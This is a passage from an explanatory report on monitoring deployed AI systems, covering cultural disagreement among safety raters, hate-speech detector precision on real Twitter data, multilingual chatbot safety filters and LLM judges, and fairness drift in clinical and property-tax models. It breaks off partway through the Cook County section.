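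The conclusion holds, but some performance does carry over. The sepsis model reached the same sensitivity at four health systems once each had its own threshold, and the breast-screening model still ranked images well eight years later. In both cases, though, the researchers had a reasonably stable idea of who was ill. If a new community defines the outcome differently, a local test that uses the old definition can produce excellent figures without detecting the mismatch.

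### Evidence that judgements differ

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared how members and non-members of a group judge posts about that group. They took 2,520 machine-generated statements about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and used a language model to write conversations around them, which brought the total to 6,822 posts. They recruited 828 people in the United States and had each post rated by three members of the group it concerned and three outsiders. The raters scored how toxic the post would be to that group from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

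Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. In most of these cases, outsiders saw harm where members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. So no single correction, such as making a filter stricter, would bring outsiders' labels into line with members'.

Some of that 27.5% is probably due to chance, because panels of three are small. Suppose everyone, member or not, has a 20% chance of calling a certain post toxic. A panel of three would reach a "toxic" majority 10.4% of the time, and two such panels would disagree 18.6% of the time even though the groups don't differ. Comparing two panels of members would show how much disagreement to expect from chance. But chance can't easily explain why the direction of disagreement depends on the group, and the ratings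 of members and outsiders differed significantly overall.

Saakyan and colleagues looked for differences between parts of the world. They screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both where raters came from and their demographic details. They then sorted countries into cultural zones according to answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and broke each rating down roughly like this:

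rating = baseline + demographics + cultural zone + individual rater + item + noise

Adding the cultural zone to a model that already included age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved its fit in six of the eight datasets, but the effect was small. On average, the zone accounted for 4.6% of the variation between raters. The largest figure, 18.5%, came from a dataset in which raters from different cultures judged different images, which makes the comparison less reliable. Without that dataset, the average falls to 2.7%, so two people from the same zone can evidently disagree a great deal.

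Small average effects can still matter for particular posts. Saakyan and colleagues also divided countries into four broad groups by their values and counted the items that only one group would probably judge unsafe. These made up 10.9% of the largest dataset (485 of 4,453 items) and a similar share of most of the others. In a dataset of 990 chatbot conversations, 107 would be flagged only by raters in India and 23 only by raters in the United States.

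The rate of about 10% depends on a lenient cut-off. An item counts if the estimated probability that exactly one group considers it unsafe is more than 50%. If two of three raters in one group call an item unsafe and none of three in another do, the method gives a 69% chance that most of the first group would call it unsafe and a 94% chance that most of the second would call it safe. Multiplying these gives 64%, so the item counts. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the cut-off to 70%, the rate fell to about 3%. Both rates are shares of all items, not of the unsafe ones.

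*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tests for harm that an outsider may not recognise. It contains 10,709 prompts for image generators, each describing a scene that looks ordinary but has a harmful meaning in one of six regions, for example because it includes an insulting gesture or a coded political symbol. At least two independent sources document each meaning, and a native speaker from the region confirmed that each prompt was harmful there. Another 2,648 prompts, whose harm is obvious anywhere, serve as controls.

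A language model then scored each prompt for harm from 0 to 10, once without cultural information and six more times in the role of an expert on each region, with notes on the region's history and norms. For the culture-specific prompts, the model's average score was 7.74 in the role of the relevant region's expert and 6.92 without a role, a gap of 0.82. For the controls, the gap was −0.02.

The experts' knowledge seems to matter, not just the instruction to act as an expert. The East Asian expert scored East Asian prompts 7.67 with the right notes, 7.45 with no notes and 7.16 with notes about Europe. But the contrast with the controls was weaker for other models. GPT-5.5 raised its scores by 0.58 on the East Asian prompts, but also by 0.25 on the controls.

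These scores also come from language models role-playing as people. Saakyan and colleagues tested four fairly small models, which did not reliably predict how raters from different cultures would judge a post. CuRSE-Bench is therefore good evidence that cultural information can change an automated safety score, but weaker evidence of how much real communities disagree. It leaves out Africa, Central Asia and Oceania, and all its prompts are in English.

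### Mistakes, unclear instructions and different values

Raters can disagree because one has misunderstood the job or the instructions allow two readings, even when their values don't differ. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look for these causes without asking raters to explain themselves. The software lists the features of each conversation, such as "user asks for advice" or "model changes the subject", and finds simple rules that reproduce a rater's labels. Comparing those rules with rules fitted to experts' labels shows where the rater departs from the experts.

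They applied this to 350 chatbot conversations, each with 123 people judging whether the chatbot's reply was safe. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot refused to go along with it. Those raters misunderstood the task, which better training could fix.

Others marked replies unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting. The experts considered such replies safe, but the instructions need rewriting in this case because they were unclear about whether changing the subject was enough.

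Groups of raters may disagree because they hold different values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded warmly before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. If the disagreement reflects values, training raters or using clearer wording will not resolve it, and somebody has to decide whose view to follow.

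But the same example could be a case of unclear instructions, since it also involves changing the subject. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurry and that their method shows what raters disagree about, not why. A team could clarify the instructions and ask the same people to rate the conversations again. If they still disagree, values become a more likely explanation. If they now agree, values could still have caused the original disagreement, because raters may be following a rule they think is wrong.

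### Whose standard should apply

Many studies use a person's country as a stand-in for culture, but it is a poor one. Group members and outsiders in *ModelCitizens* disagreed even though they all lived in the United States. Saakyan and colleagues accept that country-level groups oversimplify culture and recommend finer regional information where it exists. Country is still better than nothing when a company has no raters from most of the places it serves, but the company can't assume that a rater from Mumbai speaks for rural India.

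Members of smaller communities also disagree with each other. In *ModelCitizens*, agreement among raters ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, depending on which group the posts were about, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suvarna and colleagues treat members' ratings as the correct labels. This is a sensible default for judging whether a post hurts a group, but three members can't decide for everyone in it. It would be better to keep the individual ratings, so that people checking the labels later can tell which posts the members disagreed on.

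A harder objection is that some standards should be the same everywhere. One post in the data congratulated Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular countries that emphasize self-expression judged it harmful, compared with only one of five from secular countries that put more emphasis on economic and physical security. A platform that followed the majority in each place might leave such posts up where gay people have the least protection.

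*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) notes that cultural freedom has limits in human rights law and must coexist with equality, non-discrimination and respect for human dignity. Selbst and colleagues put more weight on the right of communities to define their own norms, and warn that fixing a norm in code means taking a side. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the meaning of a post can vary while the standard stays the same. A platform can prohibit caste insults everywhere and still need people who know which words are caste insults. This doesn't settle every case, because raters who disagreed about the post on the Catholic Church probably understood it in much the same way but differed over how much respect a church deserves.

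### One post in two communities

Suppose a slang word is usually a friendly greeting in community A and usually an insult in community B. Each community produces 1,000 posts consisting of just this word. Local readers judge 100 of the posts in A and 700 of those in B to be harmful. A moderation model that receives only the text can't distinguish the posts, so after training on all 2,000 it gives each the same score, 0.40. A removal threshold above 0.40 leaves them all up, and a lower one removes them all.

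| Rule | Harmful posts left up | Harmless posts removed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up everywhere | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Remove everywhere | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Leave up in A, remove in B | 100 | 300 | 400 |

If both kinds of error count equally, the best single threshold leaves everything up, including 700 insults in B. If a missed insult counts twice as much as a wrongful removal, the weighted error total is 1,600 for leaving everything up and 1,200 for removing everything, so the best single threshold removes everything, including 900 harmless posts in A. Using a different rule in each community gives a lower total under either weighting.

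Suppose the company leaves every post up and hires all its reviewers from A. They read B's posts as they would read their own and judge 100 in each community to be harmful. The company would measure 90% accuracy in both places and no fairness gap, even though people in B would judge the model right only 30% of the time there. Checking for changes in the inputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the posts are identical.

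Reviewers from B would expose the problem, and separate rules for each community would reduce it. But the company would have to know which community each post belongs to, and some people belong to both. A greeting written in A may also reach readers in B, and then neither community's rule suits everyone who sees it.

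## Language models and content moderation across languages and countries

A hate-speech detector's test scores can differ greatly from its performance in use. Academic test sets often contain a much larger share of hate than people post on an ordinary day. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested public detectors on an ordinary day's posts instead.

### One day of Twitter

The team took all 375 million tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022 and removed the retweets. It drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and for each of four countries whose users tweet mostly in English (Kenya, Nigeria, India and the United States). Three annotators labeled every tweet hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was final. A hateful tweet attacks or threatens people because they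 belong to a group, while an offensive one may swear or insult without doing that. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful.

The researchers tested popular open detectors for each language, two small general-purpose language models, and the Perspective API, a widely used service that scores how toxic a text is. They ran the models on the new data (HateDay), on existing academic datasets, and on HateCheck, a set of functional tests that each target a known difficulty. These are the average scores:

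| Test data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| HateCheck functional tests | 87.2% |
| Academic datasets | 40% |
| HateDay | 9.4% |

### How average precision works

Precision is another name for positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right. To calculate average precision, sort the posts from the highest score to the lowest. At each hateful post, work out the precision of everything down to that point, then average those figures. Suppose 1,000 posts include five hateful ones, and a model ranks them as follows:

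| Rank of the hateful post | Hateful posts so far | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5% |

The average precision is 26.5%, even though all five posts are in the top fifth of the ranking. A perfect ranking would score 100%. In a large sample, a random ranking scores about the same as the prevalence, so it would score about 0.5% if 0.5% of posts were hateful.

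The score a detector would get by chance depends on the share of hateful examples in the test set. One English detector scored 65.9% on HateCheck and 0.6% on HateDay, a set of real tweets in which about 0.4% of the English ones are hateful. Its HateDay score was hardly better than chance, and its HateCheck score was probably high largely because that test has a high share of hateful examples.

So part of the fall from 87.2% to 9.4% happens because hate is rare on Twitter, and would happen even if the posts were no harder to judge. But platforms need to find rare posts, so the lower figure is the better guide to how useful a detector would be on Twitter.

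### Comparing languages and countries

With the best model for each language, average precision was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The differences between countries were larger:

| Country | Hateful tweets | Average precision of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 30.9% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% |

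The scores for India and the United States are both about 25 times their respective chance levels, so India's score being more than three times as high doesn't mean that detection works that much better there. As with the sepsis model, a smaller share of the cases a detector flags are real where cases are rarer. A detector that caught half of all hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others would have a precision of 63% in India, 33% in the United States and 17% in Kenya. Dividing by the chance level is only a rough correction, because average precision doesn't rise in exact proportion to prevalence.

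The Kenyan score is also very uncertain because the sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 15%.

Another explanation for Nigeria's score is that the best detector there came from an earlier project whose definition and instructions partly shaped HateDay's guidelines, so the model had in effect learned the annotators' rules. The Perspective API, which had not learned those rules, scored 8.6% on the same tweets. A good score can mean that a model applies the testers' definition of hate, which helps a platform only if the platform uses that definition too.

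### What the detectors get wrong

Many false alarms are offensive tweets that don't attack a group. On average, these made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking. Offensive and hateful tweets share a lot of vocabulary, and offensive ones are far more common, with 19 for every hateful one in Portuguese.

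Detectors also flag posts that quote hate without endorsing it. In one high-scoring tweet, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. Automatically removing such posts would silence some people who object to hate. Other false alarms were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the conversation.

Detectors also miss some kinds of hate more often than others. Attacks on political groups were overrepresented among the missed tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in seven. Attacks based on religion or race were usually underrepresented. Tonneau and colleagues compared these results with the targets that academic datasets cover, and found that the datasets often neglect political hate, which made up 66% of all hate in the German sample.

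Across the 12 samples, detectors did better where the targets in academic datasets more closely matched the targets on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). Having more data didn't clearly help. English has about 590,000 labeled examples and French about 18,000, yet the best model's average precision was 10.1% for English and 37.7% for French. Twelve samples are too few to establish why, but a team with money for more labels should probably find out first which groups people attack in the place concerned.

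Caste is an example of why that check has to be local. Hate based on caste appeared only in the Indian sample, so a dataset from another country may contain no examples of it. Three of the five Indian datasets in the comparison cover caste, but a company can still miss caste hate if it uses an English-language detector built outside India.

### Sorting posts for human reviewers

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, examines 540,000 tweets from the same day, languages and countries. For each language and country, the team drew 30,000 tweets at random and 15,000 more favoring those with likes, replies or shares.

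The audit's estimate of how common hate was is much lower than HateDay's, at 0.29% across the eight languages. This is probably mainly because HateDay counted attacks on political groups, while the audit followed Twitter's policy, which protected groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender. Without political hate, HateDay's German figure would fall from 1.0% to about 0.34%, not far from the audit's 0.25%.

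The definition doesn't fully explain the difference between the two estimates. In India, religious hate alone made up about 0.7% of tweets in HateDay, but all kinds of hate together made up only 0.56% in the audit. The audit's lead author also reviewed every tweet that any annotator had called hateful, which may have removed some borderline cases. A company that changed its definition or its checks in this way between two reports would appear to have cut hate by more than half.

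The audit provides a cleaner comparison between French and Turkish, because hate was about equally common in both (0.60% and 0.50%). The Perspective API was the best detector in each language, with an average precision of 31% in French and 2% in Turkish. The small difference in prevalence can't explain that gap. Perspective did not officially support Turkish when the team tested it for HateDay.

The team also gave GPT-5.1, a much more capable language model from OpenAI, a definition of hate and asked for a yes-or-no answer on each tweet. It caught a large share of the hate, but with very low precision. The instruction to count even subtle negativity towards a group may have added false alarms, and newer models or better instructions may do better. Still, the result suggests that even a strong general model should not remove posts on its own.

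Detectors are more useful for deciding what reviewers should read first. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, reviewers who read the top 32,000 would find about 1,450 hateful tweets, or one in every 22 they read, compared with one in 345 if they read at random.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated how many reviewers each language would need. They assumed that three people check each tweet, each person reads 100 tweets an hour, and high-scoring, popular tweets are reviewed first. German needed roughly 1,000 moderators to prevent most early engagement with hate, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Arabic makes up 6.6% of original tweets and German 0.7%, and the Arabic detector is weaker. Staffing each language in proportion to its posts would therefore leave Arabic speakers less protected than German speakers.

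With the moderator numbers the company reported in 2023, the simulation prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate speech in the six languages with reported figures. English, French and German users got meaningful protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users got almost none. These results depend on an assumed working speed for moderators and an estimate that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. Preventing 80% of the engagement in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderator positions, or about 7,200 if each tweet were checked by one person instead of three.

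The audit also examined how Twitter responded. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including some that users had deleted themselves. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted hate, almost the same as the 8.2% of other users it suspended. Removal rates ranged from 9% in Portuguese to 26% in English, but the Portuguese figure is based on only 32 hateful tweets. The audit could reliably detect only very large differences between languages, of roughly 18 to 26 percentage points.

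### Chatbots and safety filters

A chatbot can answer the same request safely in one language and unsafely in another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government bodies from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya. The bodies tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safety rules, and people judged whether the replies were acceptable.

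On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Replies in most other languages were acceptable slightly less often than those in English, and all languages were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other, so a company can't safely treat English results as an upper limit for other languages. Both models are old, so these figures are weak evidence about current chatbots.

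Most of the prompts were also translated from English, so they can reveal a weakness in Telugu but may miss a danger that exists only where people speak Telugu. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) took a more local approach with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of ten countries, they collected 20 local sensitivities and hid each one in five everyday requests. For example, a user might ask for help planning a thank-you gift in France and mention chrysanthemums, which the French associate with death. The model passes if it notices the problem without being asked to look for it.

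Models that resisted attempts to extract harmful content weren't always good at noticing these details. A company that tested only for resistance could miss this weakness, which is a reason to measure the two abilities separately.

The cultural awareness score excludes replies that don't engage with the request. This separates cultural knowledge from language skill, but it can overrate a model that often fails to understand requests. If a model gives 60 relevant replies to 100 requests, and 30 of those replies identify the problem, its score is 50%, although it helped in only 30% of cases. A monitor should report both percentages.

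Companies often use a separate model, called a filter, to check a chatbot's replies before users see them. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) built a filter for Arabic and English and compared it with existing ones on five publicly available safety tests. They translated the tests into Arabic and measured each filter's F1 score (higher is better).

| Filter | English | Arabic |
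|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| WildGuard | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FanarGuard (2 billion parameters) | 0.84 | 0.82 |

WildGuard and MD-Judge were the best filters in English and the worst in Arabic. Anyone who chose a filter by its English score could have left Arabic speakers with very little protection.

Translated tests don't cover Arab social norms, so the team also collected 1,008 culturally sensitive questions, mostly from records of replies that users of an Arabic chatbot had flagged. Three annotators rated several models' answers from 1 to 5. About 20% of the answers from two models built for Arabic scored below 3, compared with 30% to 37% for general-purpose models. Even a model designed for a region can break its norms fairly often, at least on questions chosen for their difficulty.

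Fatehkia and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their filter agrees with people more closely than people agree with each other. The larger version's ratings differed from the human average by 0.79 points, against 0.80 for a typical annotator. But they compared the filter with the average of three people and each annotator with the average of only two, which varies more. On another measure of agreement, where higher is better, the annotators scored 0.64 and the filter 0.54. The filter clearly beat the general language models that the team used as judges, which scored 0.38.

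### When the judge has the same blind spots

People can't read millions of conversations, so companies increasingly use one language model to grade another's responses. This works as monitoring only if the grading model detects the other model's mistakes. Both may have been trained on similar text, with plenty of English and little Telugu, so the grading model may miss the same Telugu insults as the model it grades.

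Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies in each of two languages, and the judge makes no false accusations:

| | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful replies the judge catches | 90 | 80 |
| Harm rate on the dashboard | 9% | 8% |

The chatbot is twice as harmful in Telugu, but the dashboard makes Telugu look slightly safer. If the chatbot got worse in Telugu in ways the judge couldn't recognise, the dashboard figure wouldn't change.

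The accuracy of automated judges varies by language. In the government test, the judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the chatbot gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge accepted the reply because of the warning. Such errors make a chatbot look safer than it is. Vij and colleagues conclude that an automated judge is a useful starting point but that people still need to check its work.

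A language model used as a judge can change its verdict when only the language of the content changes. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares verdicts on the same content in several languages and finds much less consistency in languages with little training data. Larger models and models with multilingual training were no more consistent, so using a larger model may not solve the problem.

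Average agreement between models and people can look reassuring. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 3,000 replies. Agreement averaged 0.63 across languages (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In XL-SafetyBench, GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 87.6% of the cultural cases they checked, but the checks left out three of the test's ten countries: France, Indonesia and Türkiye. Native speakers also chose the test's cultural sensitivities from those proposed by language models, so a taboo that no model proposed was unlikely to be included.

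Many researchers don't take even these precautions. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used language models as judges for multilingual work or for languages with little training data. It finds that researchers tend to trust the verdicts too much and usually rely on a single judge. Only one paper combined the verdicts of several. Using several judges is sensible, but those trained on similar data may all miss the same insults.

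The most direct remedy is for native speakers to read a random sample of the replies the judge accepted. In the example above, 200 accepted replies in each language would contain about two harmful ones in English and about 26 in Telugu, which would expose the problem at once. Reading only the replies the judge flagged would never reveal it.

### What conversation records can show about each region

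A test can miss a problem because its questions don't match what people use the chatbot for. Conversation records show what people use it for, but they also contain medical worries, family disputes and other private matters. Privacy-preserving analysis is meant to extract general patterns without letting staff read individual chats. In a typical design, software removes names and other identifying details, a language model briefly summarizes each conversation, and a further step groups similar summaries. Staff see only the groups that include more than a minimum number of people.

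They can then compare countries or languages. A company might learn that 12% of its conversations in Kenya are about crops and livestock, compared with 1% in the United States, and that the chatbot refuses more of the Kenyan questions. It might also notice a new use that nobody considered when testing the model, such as farmers asking about pesticide doses. These patterns suggest where to look for errors, but they don't show whether the chatbot was right to refuse or gave the correct doses.

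The minimum group size protects privacy but can hide small communities. If the minimum is 1,000 people and only 600 Telugu speakers ask about pesticides, their questions are merged into a broader group or left out of the results. The summaries may also be wrong in the languages the model understands least, a problem they share with the judge. Language is an uncertain guide to region, since a Telugu speaker may live in London. People who got bad answers may also have stopped using the chatbot and left few records.

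The company can still use the results without reading anyone's chats. It can pay native speakers to write new questions on each region's common topics, then have local experts grade the chatbot's answers. If a tenth of Kenyan conversations are about farming, a tenth of the questions in the Kenyan test can be too. Unlike the score from a translated English test, the score would then reflect what Kenyans ask the chatbot.

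## Fairness drift: gaps between groups that change after deployment

A model can work equally well for two groups when a hospital starts using it, but better for one than the other a few years later. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, called this fairness drift and defined it as performance that drifts differently across subpopulations. They left open the question of when a hospital should pause a model because of it. Gaps in a model's decisions, such as how often it flags people from each group, can also change, sometimes while its error rates stay the same.

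### Three ways to compare groups

Three common measures of fairness use quantities from the sepsis table:

- Equalized odds holds when the model has the same true positive rate (TPR, another name for sensitivity) and the same false positive rate (FPR, the share of healthy people it flags) in each group. Equal opportunity, the rule in the training-scheme example, requires only the first of these.
- Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of each group.
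- Predictive parity holds when a flag is equally likely to be right in each group, so the groups have the same positive predictive value.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what happens to each fairness measure when a condition becomes more common in one group than in another. They assume that P(X | Y, group) stays fixed, so the sick members of a group have the same mix of inputs as before, and so do the healthy members. This is label shift within each group, by an amount that can differ between groups.

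Under that assumption, equalized odds can't change. The TPR is the share of a group's sick members whose scores reach the threshold. If the distribution of their inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of their scores, and the same share reaches the threshold. The same reasoning applies to healthy members and the FPR.

The flag rate does change. If π (pi) is the prevalence in a group, then:

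flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

positive predictive value = π × TPR / flag rate

Suppose the model has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in two groups, A and B, and 10% of each group has the disease. Prevalence in B then rises to 20%. For 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

| | Group A, and group B at launch | Group B later |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 160 |
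| False flags | 90 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 40 |
| Flag rate | 17% | 24% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 67% |

Demographic parity and predictive parity held at launch but now fail, while equalized odds still holds. The model's extra flags in B are justified, since correct flags have doubled and false ones have fallen. But the number of sick people it misses in B has also doubled. Equalized odds doesn't reflect this increase because it compares rates, and the model still misses one in five sick people.

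### Why equal flag rates rarely last

The flag rate equals FPR + π × (TPR − FPR), so it rises linearly with prevalence. In the example, each percentage point of prevalence adds 0.7 percentage points to the flag rate.

Suppose the flag rates of A and B are equal both before and after prevalence changes. Subtracting the earlier equation from the later one gives:

(change in π in A) × (TPR − FPR in A) = (change in π in B) × (TPR − FPR in B)

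This is the basis of what Asiaee and Aryan call a shift-robust impossibility result. A model that does better than chance in both groups can't satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of prevalences unless the changes happen to balance in exactly this way. In the example, the right side is 10 × 0.7 = 7 points and the left side is zero, so parity fails. Prevalence in A would also have to rise by 10 points to preserve it. If TPR − FPR were only 0.35 in A, prevalence there would have to rise by 20 points. (Asiaee and Aryan also remark that parity survives when prevalence changes by the same ratio in both groups, but this works only if the groups have the same FPR.)

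Predictive parity is just as easily lost. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by TPR / FPR, which is eight here. Predictive parity therefore lasts only if the odds of disease change by the same factor in both groups. The odds rose from 1:9 to 1:4 in B, a factor of 2.25, but did not change in A.

A hospital could restore equal flag rates by giving each group its own threshold. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that estimates each group's new prevalence from unlabeled data, rescales the scores and then chooses the thresholds. In a simulated population, it cut the gap in flag rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.0, while accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81%. But the gap in equalized odds (the sum of the differences in TPR and FPR) grew from 2.9 points to about 15, and the gap in predictive value grew from 14.4 points to about 23. Choosing thresholds without rescaling the scores cut the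 gap in flag rates almost as much, to 2.3 points.

In the worked example, returning B's flag rate to 17% would mean withdrawing 70 of its 240 flags just after the group has become sicker. That is hard to defend if a flag leads to treatment. It may be easier if a flag leads to something unpleasant, such as a fraud investigation, because a higher flag rate may then put more innocent people in the group under suspicion.

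### When the new cases look different

These results may not hold if the sick members of a group become harder or easier for the model to detect. Suppose prevalence in B rises because doctors start screening the group and find milder cases. If the model catches only half of the 100 extra cases, it catches 130 of 200 in total. The TPR in B then falls from 80% to 65%, so equalized odds no longer holds.

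The flag rate in B would then be 21% instead of 24%, and the gap with A would be 4 points instead of 7. On a dashboard that showed only flag rates, this would look like the milder problem. The hospital needs labels from B to find out that the model now misses more than a third of B's sick members.

The assumption can fail for other reasons. A clinic that mostly serves one group may buy a new blood analyser, or doctors may start to diagnose the disease differently in that group, which changes what the label means. Asiaee and Aryan warn against using changes in prevalence to dismiss fairness concerns that have other causes. Anyone who attributes a new gap to a rise in prevalence in one group should therefore check that the group's TPR and FPR have stayed the same.

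### Ten years of surgery on US veterans

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed these gaps for a decade, using records of 1,739,666 operations on patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They built three models to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and tested them on each quarter's operations from 2014 to 2023, comparing women with men, and Black patients with White patients.

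Each model came in two versions. One stayed as it was in 2013. For the other, software tracked calibration across all patients together and rescaled the scores when calibration got worse. It rescaled the death model's scores twice, the readmission model's six times and the pneumonia model's four times.

| Gap | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
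| Death: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | No clear difference from the original |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed stable, so ended up larger than in the original |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Still widened |
| Readmission: accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | Stable |

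Over ten years, the pneumonia model's calibration gap between women and men narrowed while its accuracy gap widened, so whether the model became fairer depends on the measure. Specificity also drifted for both sexes in all three models, which could not have happened if the mix of inputs among healthy patients of each sex had stayed the same. The assumption behind Asiaee and Aryan's results therefore did not hold here.

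A narrower gap did not always mean that the model had improved. The calibration gap for pneumonia closed because the original model's predictions got worse for men while staying about the same for women. Updating the model improved calibration, mainly for men, which reopened the gap. Anyone who looked only at the gap would prefer the original model, even though the updated one was better for men and no worse for women.

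Which group a gap favours can also depend on the measure. At the start, accuracy was 9 to 13 percentage points higher for women than for men, depending on the model. But the share of readmissions that the readmission model caught was 14 points lower for women than for men, and the share of pneumonia cases that the pneumonia model caught was 18 points lower. Complications were less common among women, so a model could be right about most women while missing many of those who had complications.

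Davis and colleagues suggest that the uneven effect of updating is related to group size, since men made up 91% of cases. Suppose a model's predicted risks are one percentage point too low for men and correct for women. A single correction that makes the average right for the whole population adds 0.91 points to every prediction. Overall calibration then looks perfect, but men's risks are still 0.09 points too low and women's are now 0.91 points too high.

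One alternative is to correct the model separately for each group. In a credit-scoring experiment with a simulated recession, *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that recalibrating the model by group reduced the average gap in approval rates by about 2.6 percentage points, without changing how well the model ranked borrowers. But equal approval rates don't imply equal error rates, as the threshold experiment showed.

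The veterans' study was exploratory. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter cut-off than usual for statistical significance. They could compare only women with men and Black patients with White patients, because other racial groups were too small to follow every quarter. The results are good evidence that updating a model can help or harm fairness, but they don't show how often it does either.

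### Checking whether an update narrowed a gap

A hospital can check whether an update helped by running the updated and original models on the same new cases and comparing their fairness gaps. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) used simulations to test how reliable this comparison is, and found a problem with using the size of a gap as a measure.

Even if a model has the same TPR in two groups, the measured rates will differ a little by chance. Because the size of a gap is never negative, these chance differences don't cancel out, and a gap of zero looks like a small positive one. In one example, the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 percentage points. With 500 relevant cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, the original model's measured gap averages about 2 points, so the update seems to have added about 3 points instead of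 5.

Averaging ten such periods makes the estimate steadier but does not correct it, so an auditor would become more confident in the wrong number. More cases in each period would help, but they are especially hard to get for small groups.

The choice of statistical method also affects what an audit concludes. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the same data using two standard methods. The first method gave a definite answer in 81 audits, of which three were wrong. The second gave a definite answer in 419, of which 43 were wrong, and 13 of those 43 wrong answers were that updating had reduced the gap when it had not. A hospital using the second method would get more correct answers, but it would also be falsely reassured more often.

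They also compared updated models with frozen ones at predicting who has a job, using US Census data. Updating reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 percentage points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When they weighted the same predictions by the number of people each record represents, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points. Auditors should therefore report each group's rates as well as the gap, and state which population the figures describe.

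### Property tax in Cook County

In property tax, a fairness gap can change while the model's output stays the same. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, sets a value for each home, and the owner's tax bill depends on it. By the usual standard, the tax is fair if the county values every home at the same fraction of its market price. For years, the county valued cheaper homes at a higher fraction than expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes paid a higher effective tax rate. Economists call such a tax regressive.

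Until 2018, the county used a simple formula for each township and adjusted the results by hand without documenting the changes. A new assessor then introduced a machine-learning system that used more detailed data on homes and their locations. The county revalues a third of its territory each year, so the system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern and western suburbs in 2023. Each area's values stay largely fixed for three years.

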